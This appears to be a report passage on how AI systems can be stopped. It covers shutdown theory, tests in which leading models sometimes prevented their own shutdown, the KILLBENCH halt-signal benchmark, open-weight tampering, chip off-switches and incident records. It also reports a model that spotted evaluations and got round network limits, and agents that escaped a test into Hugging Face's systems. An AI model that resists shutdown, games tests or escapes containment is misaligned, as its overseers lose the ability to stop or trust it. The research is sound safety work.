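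*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates the First Theorem and examines whether the theorem supports a much stronger claim, which the paper calls Catastrophic Shutdown Difficulty. The theorem alone seems too weak to support it. The theorem predicts what an agent would choose if it could change the odds of a shutdown, but not how often agents will be able to change them or how much damage they would do. An agent that would like to keep running is still easy to stop if it has no access to the shutdown switch.

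*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses an unorthodox proposal to make shutdown the AI's primary goal, which deliberately breaks Thornley's second requirement. A system that became powerful enough to overcome its safeguards would then have a reason to use that power to switch itself off. Conitzer also warns that the system might shut itself down in a catastrophic way, or first launch other powerful AI systems to make sure that its shutdown succeeds.

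### Why the stop command needs priority

A simpler idea is to reward an agent for obeying the stop command, but Benavoli and colleagues show that enough remaining work will outweigh a bonus of any size. Suppose obeying earns a bonus of 100 and each completed task earns 10. The agent obeys with 5 tasks left, because ignoring the command would earn only 50, but carries on with 20 tasks left, because finishing them would earn 200.

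An infinite bonus would always be enough, but it would make the agent useless. Every plan that obeyed the command would have the same infinite score, so the agent would have no basis for choosing good work over bad.

Their solution gives each plan two scores, one for how well it obeys the human's command and one for the value of the tasks it completes. The agent compares plans by obedience first and considers task value only when plans are equally obedient. No amount of completed work can then make up for ignoring a stop, but the agent can still choose the better of two equally obedient ways to do its job. If the human orders the agent to continue, staying on ranks higher than shutting down, so the agent has no reason to seek shutdown either.

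This proof assumes that the value of obeying doesn't depend on the task, as with an emergency stop on a machine. It also assumes that the human's command is clear and that the agent can choose whether to be on or off.

Teaching this ranking by example would be difficult. If the training data don't record whether the human had ordered a stop, the system learns whatever people preferred most often. It then tends to resist shutdown or to seek it, depending on the mix of examples. Benavoli and colleagues would build the ranking into the system and let it learn only the value of tasks. They leave open how to do this, which is a large gap because a language model's behaviour comes from billions of trained numbers, with no obvious place for a fixed order of goals.

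Absolute priorities can also paralyse a system. A car that put "do not kill" above everything else might never drive, because every trip carries a small risk of killing someone. Benavoli and colleagues think a stop command largely avoids this because it is clear and people can prepare for its consequences. For example, when an autopilot switches off, a qualified pilot takes over. The argument therefore depends on somebody having arranged a safe state in advance. An agent could still be paralysed if it were unsure whether an ordinary task might interfere with a later stop, because under a strict ranking even a tiny reduction in that risk would outweigh all its other work.

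An AI agent could obey a shutdown command while a helper program it had started earlier kept running. *Human Control* (2023) separates an AI system's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, which counts as complete only when any subagents have shut down too. A legal duty that covered only the agent's response to the command would not ensure that its subagents stopped.

### Tests of shutdown resistance

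Schlatter and colleagues tested whether large language models would let themselves be shut down before finishing their work. In Benavoli and colleagues' simplified account, a model receives three tasks and learns during the first that it will be shut down when it starts the next. Some models allowed the shutdown, but several leading ones, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes prevented it and continued with the tasks.

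Shutdown resistance therefore occurs in models from at least three companies. But the result gives little idea of how common it is, because "sometimes" is not a rate that a regulator could apply to products, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

One objection is that the models received conflicting orders. They had to complete three tasks and also accept a shutdown that made finishing those tasks impossible. A model that carried on may have put the wrong order first, without having any general tendency to keep itself running.

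Developers give models standing instructions in a system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over what the user writes. If the models were merely unsure which instruction took priority, putting the instruction to allow shutdown in the system prompt should have made them comply more often. In the experiment, most became more likely to resist. That counts against the simplest version of the objection, but it doesn't show that the models valued their own survival. They may not rank instructions in the way their developers intend.

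The cause of a failure matters less for designing a safeguard than for theory, since a stop that fails because the model misread an instruction has still failed. The comparison also weakens the case for an easy form of compliance, in which a developer writes "always allow shutdown" into the system prompt and tells the regulator that the product has a stop.

Another objection is that the setting was artificial. The tasks were simple and nobody stood to lose anything, so a model might have treated the shutdown as one more obstacle in a puzzle. A model that recognised a test could also behave better than it would in ordinary use, as Volkswagen's software did in emissions tests. This concern applies to newer models too. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025, since updated to cover later systems) cites audits of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic disclosed in 2026. The audits found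 signs that the model recognised shutdown scenarios as evaluations without saying so, and found that it occasionally got round network restrictions during training. Good results in shutdown tests are therefore weaker evidence than they appear, and bad results may be too.

### Halting a malicious agent from outside

The experiments by Schlatter and colleagues concern a model whose operator wants it to stop, but sometimes the operator is the one misusing the model. If a criminal sends an agent to collect personal data from a website, the site's owner can't withdraw the agent's credentials or shut down the servers it runs on, but does control the text that the agent reads on the site. Lee and colleagues built a benchmark called KILLBENCH to measure whether such text can make a malicious agent halt.

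The benchmark has 550 malicious tasks on seven purpose-built websites. The tasks fall into eight categories, including harassment, misinformation, collecting personal data and searching sites for security weaknesses. Another 250 harmless tasks test whether the halt signal also disrupts legitimate agents. The researchers tested agents running on Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, and on a Qwen variant without the usual safety training. Some agents could interpret images, and others had been prepared in advance to disregard halt signals. The researchers compared four kinds of signal with no signal.

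Scoring a halt is less straightforward than it seems, because an agent may refuse a malicious task before it ever reaches the signal. A made-up set of 100 runs shows how the benchmark deals with this:

| What the agent does | Runs |
|---|---|
| Refuses before seeing the signal | 40 |
| Halts on first seeing the signal, before doing harm | 30 |
| Halts after completing part of the harmful task | 10 |
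| Never halts | 20 |

The signal halted 30% of all runs before any harm. Only 60 runs reached the signal, so it halted half of those. The benchmark uses this second figure as its main measure because the signal would otherwise look ineffective when a model refused most malicious tasks on its own.

Lee and colleagues describe their results as discouraging. The probability that an agent halted depended strongly on the underlying model. All four signals also disturbed harmless agents. The operator of a public website would therefore have to weigh the benefit of halting malicious agents against the harm to customers whose assistants stopped working.

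The benchmark measures this trade-off as the drop in harmless agents' success rate for each percentage point of malicious runs halted. If a signal halts 30% of malicious runs before any harm and cuts the success rate of harmless agents from 60% to 45%, the drop is half a percentage point for each point halted. A signal that stopped every agent would look perfect if researchers tested it only on attackers. A chemical plant facing the same conflict can add independent sensors, while the website must rely on the agent's own reading of the text.

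The measured rates are also upper limits on what a website could achieve. The researchers placed the signal on the second page each agent visited and made sure the agent's software passed it on. A real agent might skip the page or never receive that part of the text. If a signal reached 60% of agents and halted half of those, it would stop 30% overall.

Lee and colleagues argue that legal demands for kill switches are unenforceable without evidence that such switches work. KILLBENCH tests only one kind of switch, a halt signal on a website. That signal depends on the agent obeying it, and an attacker can choose a model that ignores it. Laws usually address the firms that provide or deploy AI, which can cut off access to the model or revoke credentials without the agent's cooperation. The poor results are a reason to place stops with these firms, and they don't suggest that the firms can't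 halt their own systems.

### What this means for systems in use

In both theory and laboratory tests, an unfinished task can be enough to make an AI system resist being stopped. Its willingness to stop also depends on features that an outsider can't easily check. In the theoretical models, these are its uncertainty about what humans want and how it ranks its goals, while in the experiments, moving one instruction changed the result.

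The experiments don't confirm the theorems, though. Thornley's theorems are about agents with consistent preferences, which a language model may lack if it accepts shutdown under one wording and resists it under another. Better training on conflicting instructions might help such a model, but it wouldn't reassure anyone about a capable agent that consistently preferred to keep running.

Neither kind of evidence shows how often commercial agents resist being stopped. Measuring that would require records of real stop commands and what each agent did next. Agents in use also differ from the agents tested in how long their tasks are, which tools they can use and how closely people watch them. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment in July 2026 showed that barriers outside a model can fail too, but they were running with reduced safeguards in a test of their hacking ability.

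Perez concludes that engineers have made real progress on resistance to shutdown but have not found a robust solution. Until they do, a required stop should work even if the model doesn't cooperate. Training a model to accept shutdown is still worthwhile as a second safeguard, especially because a cooperative agent can put its work into a safe state before it halts.

Regulators could test both layers by ordering stops when an agent still has valuable work to finish. Suppose they ran 300 such drills, chosen at random from realistic situations, and the agent couldn't tell them from real stops. If no stop failed, regulators could be 95% confident that the failure rate in those situations was below about 1%.

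## What makes a required safeguard hard to enforce

When a law requires a stop mechanism, an authority has to check that it works and reaches every copy of the system. This is hard with AI because a provider can change its software overnight, users can copy a released model without limit, and the computers running the system may be in another country.

### Checking that a stop works

The most direct check is a drill in which an inspector orders an operator to halt a running agent. The inspector counts the actions completed before the halt and checks whether the agent's helper programs stop and what state they leave the work in.

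Many firms aren't ready for such a drill. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* cites a 2026 survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, in which 79% lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks, the company behind the survey, sells data security products and benefits from alarming results, but the true figure would have to be much lower for most organisations to be ready.

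Between drills, an authority could use telemetry, the records that a system automatically sends about its own operation. The operator controls these records and could omit things, so they need an independent check. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that cloud companies already record chip-hours, power use and network traffic, partly for billing. If an operator reports that it has halted an agent, the cloud charges for that agent should stop. But cloud records don't cover machines the operator owns, and they show only that a program ran, not what it did.

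Inspectors can also visit data centres. Ansari rates such visits as feasible today, though they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which would combine short-notice visits, hardware tests and constant monitoring for deception, aren't yet practical.

The provider could still replace the software after the inspector leaves. If an authority required 300 successful drills for every version and the provider updated weekly, that would mean 15,600 drills a year. Remote attestation might reduce that number. A chip with a built-in secret key signs a statement identifying the software it has loaded, so the authority can confirm that the approved version is still running. Some of Nvidia's AI chips already have a basic form of this, but Ansari concludes that it needs more research before regulators could rely on it.

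### Why a passed test may not predict later behaviour

Even an honest test of unchanged software may be a poor guide to how an AI system will behave in use. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety tests work for cars and medicines because a causal theory connects the test to later performance. The force on a car in a crash equals its mass times its deceleration. A car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h should therefore also protect them at lower speeds, where the deceleration is smaller, so regulators don't have to test every speed.

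No comparable theory exists for large AI models. They learn whatever patterns in the training data help them give the desired output, and nobody can reliably tell which patterns they use. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator testing a talking toy with a list of safe and dangerous requests. By chance, all the dangerous ones contain the word "help". A toy that refuses any request with that word gets a perfect score, but then answers a child who says "provide instructions for building a bomb".

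Mathematical proof isn't a practical alternative. Stanovsky and colleagues point out that nobody knows an efficient way to prove even that a language model always starts a sentence with a capital letter.

Testing such a model on a random sample of real tasks can estimate its failure rate without any causal theory, as long as later tasks resemble the sample. The claim that no test, however large, can indicate the model's future behaviour is therefore too strong. But the estimate becomes unreliable when users find new tasks or deliberately try to defeat the safeguard, and with AI both happen often.

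Their argument also applies much less to the parts of a stop mechanism outside the model. If an operator revokes an agent's key to a payment system, the system rejects the agent's requests whatever the model outputs. Engineers know why this works, so a few tests can support a general conclusion. They can't be as confident that the model will wind down its work safely, or that it hasn't already obtained another key. An inspector could therefore approve the revocation mechanism much as regulators approve a brake, but would have to keep sampling the model's behaviour.

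Stanovsky and colleagues propose that a person approve the decisions of AI systems in high-risk uses. For lower-risk uses, regulators would define the ways a system can fail and require a warning that these failures can't be fully prevented. Human approval acts as an interlock, but it slows the system to the speed of its reviewers. If an agent proposes 10 changes a minute and each takes two minutes to review, the firm needs 20 reviewers to keep up. Firms would face pressure to let reviewers approve changes without reading them.

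### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer that runs its own model can withdraw it. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made the model excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. The company couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than 3 million times a month. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses the two cases to show that nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing existing copies of an open-weight model.

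Users can replace the software around an open-weight model, so only safeguards trained into its weights, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, stay with the model. Researchers have mostly measured how well these refusals withstand tampering. A trained willingness to accept shutdown might be no harder to remove, but these studies didn't test it.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. It scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or a useless answer) to 1 (a specific and convincing one). Tampering counted as successful only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, since a model that has lost its abilities is less dangerous. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering.

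Five of the models had extra defences against tampering. The best of these defences lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test even before tampering, compared with 0.45 for the undefended one. Some defences did better after Hossain and colleagues tuned them against a deliberately weakened attack. In one model the harmfulness score after the attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07, but the full-strength attack still defeated the tuned defences.

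The study also found that adapting a model for a harmless purpose can weaken its safeguards. A firm that customises an open-weight model may therefore remove a safeguard without meaning to, and a rule that required tests only on the original developer's version would leave this undetected. Most of the models tested were small, but two larger ones gave similar results.

Casper and colleagues found that papers proposing defences often report that they resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful retraining, but independent testers usually break them within several hundred. Even thousands of steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also calls the effectiveness of these safeguards against real attacks uncertain.

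A more promising approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which this greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats and made the models harder to retrain. In one experiment, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, though it also discarded many harmless documents. A model trained this way could still answer questions about biological threats when researchers gave it a relevant text.

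*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions whether the filtering made the models harder to retrain. Two models can contain the same information and still respond differently to retraining because their internal numbers are arranged differently. By changing that arrangement, the researchers gave an unfiltered model much the same apparent resistance with little effort. Filtering may still keep information about a subject out of a model when it is released, but it does not guarantee that nobody can add that information later. It also does not make the model stop when told to.

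The best time to control a model is therefore before its weights are released. A developer can first offer the model on its own servers, watch how people use it, and publish the weights only if a tampered version would not be too dangerous. OpenAI tested versions of its gpt-oss models that it had retrained to be harmful, and reported that they did not reach its threshold for high capability. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. A law could make the test an interlock by barring release until the model passed.

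Developers could also keep part of the model on their own servers or tie the model to particular chips. Either would preserve a way to stop the model, but users could no longer run it independently. Splitting the model would also slow it down, and attackers might reconstruct the missing part. Encrypting the whole model isn't practical yet, because current methods handle models with tens of millions of weights, and the largest gpt-oss model has more than a thousand times as many.

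Restricting release has drawbacks, because open weights let outside researchers study models closely and keep a few companies from controlling the technology. But open weights also limit how long a company can hold back a dangerous ability by stopping its own service, since the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

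### Agents spread over many services

Even when no one has downloaded the model, one agent can depend on many firms. Suppose a company runs an agent on one cloud, using a model from a second firm. The agent starts three sub-agents on another cloud and gives each its own key to a customer database. If the first cloud provider closes the company's account, the three sub-agents keep working. If the model's provider cuts off access, the agents may switch to another provider's model.

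Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at each site where someone can halt it. He would also give authorities emergency power to order infrastructure providers to stop an agent. But a duty at each site doesn't help an authority that can't tell which sites an agent is using. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced the agents to its own test four days later.

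A common label on every request would make tracing easier. Ansari includes verified accounts and request tracing among the controls on running models. If each sub-agent had to carry the identity of the agent that started it, an operator could revoke access for that agent and all its sub-agents at once. This would work only if the services they use checked the label, and an agent that stole an outsider's key would still escape.

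Expiring credentials would help when an operator loses track of a sub-agent. If every key lasted 10 minutes unless the operator's system renewed it, a forgotten sub-agent would lose access within 10 minutes of the last renewal. Railway air brakes work similarly, stopping the train when a connection is lost. But a short network failure would also halt harmless agents, perhaps halfway through their tasks.

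Training can be spread out too. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections on several continents, so such a run has no single off switch. A developer could split one large run among cloud companies to keep each part below a reporting threshold. The run that produced BLOOM, an open model from 2022, could in theory have looked like 58 smaller ones. Cloud companies would have to share customer information to notice this, which raises privacy concerns.

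An authority that can't find every part of an agent may be tempted to cut off a whole data centre, which would also interrupt service for hundreds of unrelated customers. The damage could resemble that of October 2025, when a technical fault in Amazon's Virginia data centres disrupted banks, messaging services and games around the world for much of a day. A cut-off might not stop the agent, because many cloud services automatically restart programs at another site when the first fails.

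Withdrawing a single model can also cause widespread damage. ITPro quotes security executives who warn that firms could lose essential processes overnight and that small companies are more likely to depend on the same few models. They advise firms to list the processes that depend on AI and to have another provider's model ready. That is sensible for a hospital or a payroll office, but if the switch is automatic, it would also let a misbehaving agent carry on with the second model. A fallback should therefore start only after someone has checked whether the first model failed or an authority stopped it.

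### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

Building the limit into the chip would make it harder for users to replace, and Nvidia has tried something close to this. In February 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards intended for gamers, Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect the calculations used to mine Ethereum and run them at about half speed. The company said a secure check between the chip, its firmware and its driver software would keep anyone from removing the limit.

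The card went on sale on 25 February 2021. By mid-March, less than three weeks later, Nvidia had accidentally published a test version of the driver that lifted the limit on some computers. In May the company introduced a revised limiter on several other cards. Mining programs recovered about 70% of the full speed by August 2021 and all of it by May 2022. Ethereum ended mining that September.

The first failure came from the manufacturer's own software. Anyone who can issue official updates can also remove a limit, deliberately or by mistake. The later failures show how hard it is to slow one kind of calculation without affecting the rest. Designing an AI chip to recognise dangerous work would be harder still. Even so, a limit that lasts a year may be worth having if a delay is all that is needed.

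### An off-switch made of thousands of parts

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a design that doesn't try to recognise the work. The chip refuses to do any work without a current licence. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, each control some essential part of the chip, such as an addition or the route that data takes. Each block works as follows:

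1. When the chip is switched on, the block has a usage allowance of zero. It generates a random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner.
2. The authoriser, perhaps a regulator, signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
4. Each operation uses up part of the allowance. At zero, the block halts the logic it controls, and the chip's calculations go wrong.

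The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. The chip has to request permission because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip that is shielded and disconnected from the internet.

Attackers normally need to find only one weakness. The large number of blocks is meant to reverse that advantage, because attackers would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging adjacent circuits. Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, and he doesn't claim that unlocking a single chip is impossible.

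Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100 chip. Ansari thinks this estimate leaves too little room for protection against attackers who measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage.

An off switch that works by refusing to renew chips' licences is too slow for emergencies. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't disable a data centre. But if an authority refused to renew a licence, the chip could keep working until its allowance ran out. With three days of allowance left, 100 agents each taking 10 actions a minute could complete about 4.3 million actions. Daily or hourly licences would shorten the delay but make the chips more dependent on the network. The switch is better suited to disabling stolen or smuggled chips than to stopping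 an agent that is deleting files.

### How close chip controls are to use

Ansari assessed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware. Closing cloud accounts, inspecting data centres and controlling exports are possible now. Software that checks a chip's location needs only engineering work, while off-switches inside chips still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that such on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began at the end of 2026, they would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, and older chips would not have them.

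A related proposal would slow a chip to 1% of its normal performance, rather than stop it completely, when its licence expired. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, so licensing parts of a chip is commercially possible. But a government whose chips a foreign rival can disable has more reason to attack the lock than a customer who pays for a feature.

Ansari argues that chip controls can work against companies and criminals without being unbreakable, as long as breaking them costs more than complying. A government with specialised laboratories could probably defeat the controls on individual chips, but doing so by hand on thousands would be impractical and might leave traces that inspectors could find. A hidden flaw introduced at the factory would be more dangerous, because it could affect every chip in a production run.

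### The objection that a switch is itself a weakness

Chipmakers object that attackers could exploit a switch built for regulators. David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, argued in a company blog post in August 2025 that kill switches and hidden access would create permanent flaws outside the user's control. Less than a week earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote-shutdown functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had such functions, but the episode showed that suspicion alone can threaten sales.

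Petrie's own analysis supports part of this objection. Someone who stole the authoriser's signing keys could issue unlimited licences, and someone who destroyed every copy of them could permanently disable all the chips. He recommends storing backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to sign each licence. These measures reduce the danger but don't remove it. A fault in the security blocks could also stop lawful work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that an AI system might seize an international off-switch and use it to shut down other systems.

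The objection is much weaker against a location check, which reports where a chip is but doesn't control whether it runs. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is farther away, because the network may be congested. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

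### Chip-security bills in the United States

The leading US bill, the Chip Security Act, would require this weaker control. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the bill would require location checks on advanced AI chips, make manufacturers report credible signs of diversion, and have the Commerce Department study further safeguards.

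As of 4 December 2026, the bill was close to passing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed sources, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The version she describes would require location tracking or a way to monitor inventory for advanced chips sent abroad, but not an off-switch.

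An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, however, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for government audits. This weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible when the data centre cooperates, but it doesn't show that the software would keep reporting from a smuggled chip.

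According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the Senate passed a bill in 2026 that would give whistleblowers who report chip smuggling 10% to 30% of the resulting fines collected. Such rewards need no new hardware and could expose smugglers who know how to defeat a technical check.

### When the developer or the computers are abroad

A national authority has the most power when both the developer and the computers running the system are in its territory. If only the developer is there, the authority can still order it to withdraw a model from servers abroad, as the US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 in effect did. If only the computers are there, the authority can order the data centre to close the developer's account, but the developer may move the system to another country. If both are abroad, the authority can block the service at home or forbid local firms to buy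 it, but the system keeps running elsewhere.

Supply chains give a government influence beyond its borders. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and they depend on machines from one Dutch firm, ASML. The United States has used this dependence to restrict what China can buy. But Chinese firms could rent restricted chips in other countries instead of importing them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November to address this gap.

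According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, the rule requires licences for certain chip shipments to foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China and some other countries. A data centre may also need a licence to start serving such companies with chips it already has. To enforce that, officials must know who is really renting the chips, which a location check can't show.

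Export controls also weaken over time. Ansari warns that very strict controls can lead a rival to develop its own chips faster, and that chip-level safeguards become harder to impose once more countries can make advanced chips. More countries could gain that ability before off-switches are ready.

Countries that import chips are unlikely to accept a switch that only Washington controls. Some proposals would give a group of governments joint control, but nobody has worked out the details. The voting rule would determine how many governments it takes to stop the chips. If three of five governments had to approve each licence, it would take three refusals. If all five had to approve, any one of them could stop everyone's chips.

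### What each enforcement point can reach

The table brings these options together. The last column draws mainly on Ansari's ratings.

| Enforcement point | What it can stop | What escapes | Side effects | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | All use of the model on the developer's servers | Downloaded copies, other firms' models | Lawful customers may lose the model too | In use |
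| Agent's credentials | Access to accounts and tools | Stolen or unrecorded keys | Tasks left half finished | In use, often untested |
| Release of open weights | Publication of a dangerous model | Copies already released, models published abroad | Less outside research, more power for large developers | Possible now, but tests are immature |
| Cloud account | One customer's programs at one company | Work split among companies, privately owned computers | The customer's harmless services stop too | In use |
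| Whole data centre | Everything running in the building | Programs that restart elsewhere | Unrelated customers lose service | Possible now |
| Licence built into the chip | New chips without permission, even if hidden | Older chips, work covered by an unexpired licence | Lost keys could disable lawful chips | Probably 2032 or later |
| Chip location check | Nothing directly, but it can reveal smuggling | Remote use by foreign customers | Reveals where customers keep their chips | Close to use |
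| Export controls | Sales of new chips to certain countries | Smuggled or rented chips, chips already abroad | Encourages rival chip industries | In use |

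## How harmful AI systems have been stopped in practice

Most AI systems known to have caused harm kept running while they caused it. The best evidence comes from Perez, who studied the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. In May 2026 it held 1,480 incidents, the earliest from 2003. Perez used 80 to develop his method and coded the other 1,400. He excluded 187 of those because AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

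In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and resumed its patrol once the path was clear. The other 241 incidents involved a stop of some kind:

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| The company withdrew or suspended it | 76 | 32% |
| A government agency ordered a halt | 58 | 24% |
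| A court ordered a halt | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 | 14% |
| A technical stop built into the system | 32 | 13% |

Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after it began producing racist messages. California suspended the permit of Pony.ai, a driverless-car company, in 2021, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in São Paulo's metro in 2022. Only 13 of the 41 court orders came from private lawsuits, over matters such as negligence or breach of contract. The rest relied on public law, such as constitutional rights.

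Built-in stops come last in the table, but that doesn't show that they work badly. If such stops ended 900 of 1,000 malfunctions before anyone was harmed, and the other 100 made the news, the database would contain the 100 failures and few of the 900 successes. It includes near misses but doesn't label them, so nobody can count them. The 13% therefore mostly reflects cases in which a safeguard had already failed or nobody had fitted one.

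It is also hard to say what counts as a stop. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez doesn't count this because the harm was already complete. He does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, even though it came after one of its cars killed a pedestrian.

### Whether law or technology was missing

Perez also asked whether someone could have stopped each system. He found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 unstopped incidents, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but nobody had provided for it. By his count, a stop was technically available in 506 of these, but nobody had the legal authority to use or require it. In the remaining 126, the technology was missing.

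His main example of a legal gap is COMPAS, software that American courts used for years to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, and switching it off would have been easy. But no institution had the job of reviewing and suspending it, and the courts that heard challenges let its use continue.

The split between law and technology varies greatly with the kind of harm. The last row below overlaps with the others because it covers agents that caused any kind of harm.

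| Kind of incident | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 |
| Harm from information | 236 | 50 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Any harm by an agent | 5 | 30 |

Whether legal gaps outnumber technical ones overall depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez counted deepfakes and other harmful AI-generated content as legal gaps because he thought they mainly lacked a legal duty and a remedy that works across borders. But he also notes that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance, so a reader could call many of these gaps technical. If all 236 legal gaps in the information row were counted as technical, technology would be missing in 362 incidents and law in 270.

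The reversal for agents also needs careful interpretation, because Perez's definition covers any system that pursues a goal over several steps with little supervision, including driverless cars. Of the 30 technical gaps, 15 involved vehicles, 8 robots and only 6 software agents. The figure therefore mainly reflects machines that failed to detect a hazard in time. It is weak evidence of whether a company can halt an agent that is deleting files, where revoking a credential may be enough. Perez didn't plan this breakdown in advance and calls it exploratory.

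### How far to trust the coding

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded every incident independently. They agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of the retained incidents, and on whether a stop was feasible in about 60%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, because most incidents fall into the "no stop" category. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

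kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when coders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Here it was 0.46 for the stop and 0.32 for feasibility, which implies chance agreement of about 63% and 41%. Both kappa values are modest, although kappa tends to understate agreement when one category dominates.

Perez settled the models' disagreements using rules he set after looking at a sample of 200 incidents, and decided the cases about agents or physical harm himself. He also chose 24 hard incidents on which the models agreed, rechecked them, and changed 5. The study is a preprint dated October 2026.

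The study's most reliable finding is that most incidents involved no stop. Deciding the contested cases the other way would raise the share of such incidents from 80% to about 86%. The split between legal and technical gaps is much less certain because the study has no measure of agreement for it.

Shutdown resistance dominates the theory but is almost absent from the incident record. Perez found two possible cases. In 2022 a robotaxi run by the company Cruise drove away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it. Neither is clear evidence of a system trying to keep itself running. Cruise said its car had moved to a safer place to pull over, and the first correction to Grok may simply not have worked. The database snapshot predates the most serious agent incident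 so far, which happened in July 2026.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, was available only to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers. In the public version, filters diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

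Three days later, at 5:21 pm US Eastern time, Anthropic received a government order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that day and left its other models running.

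The order applied by citizenship, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. That would have missed a French engineer in Boston and cut off an American in Paris, whom the order didn't cover. To comply more narrowly, Anthropic would have needed to know each user's citizenship before the order arrived. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need controls based on nationality. Such controls would make another stop of this kind less disruptive, but the company would have to collect identity documents from millions of people who may never be affected.

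The government based the order on a demonstrated way around the model's safeguards but gave no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. Access returned in stages. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal, once Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the method.

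The episode is strong evidence that a developer can halt a model on its own servers within hours, without a special kill switch. Because the government didn't publish its reasons, the episode is only weak evidence that the halt prevented harm. Anthropic also didn't know at the start what it had to do to end the suspension, whereas airlines flying the Boeing 737 MAX received a list of corrections to complete before they could carry passengers again.

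In the same month, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest. Delaying a release costs the developer money but doesn't take a tool away from people who already depend on it.

### OpenAI's agents and the break-in at Hugging Face

In the June withdrawal, everyone knew which system had to stop, but in July the company didn't know that the agents it was running were attacking anyone.

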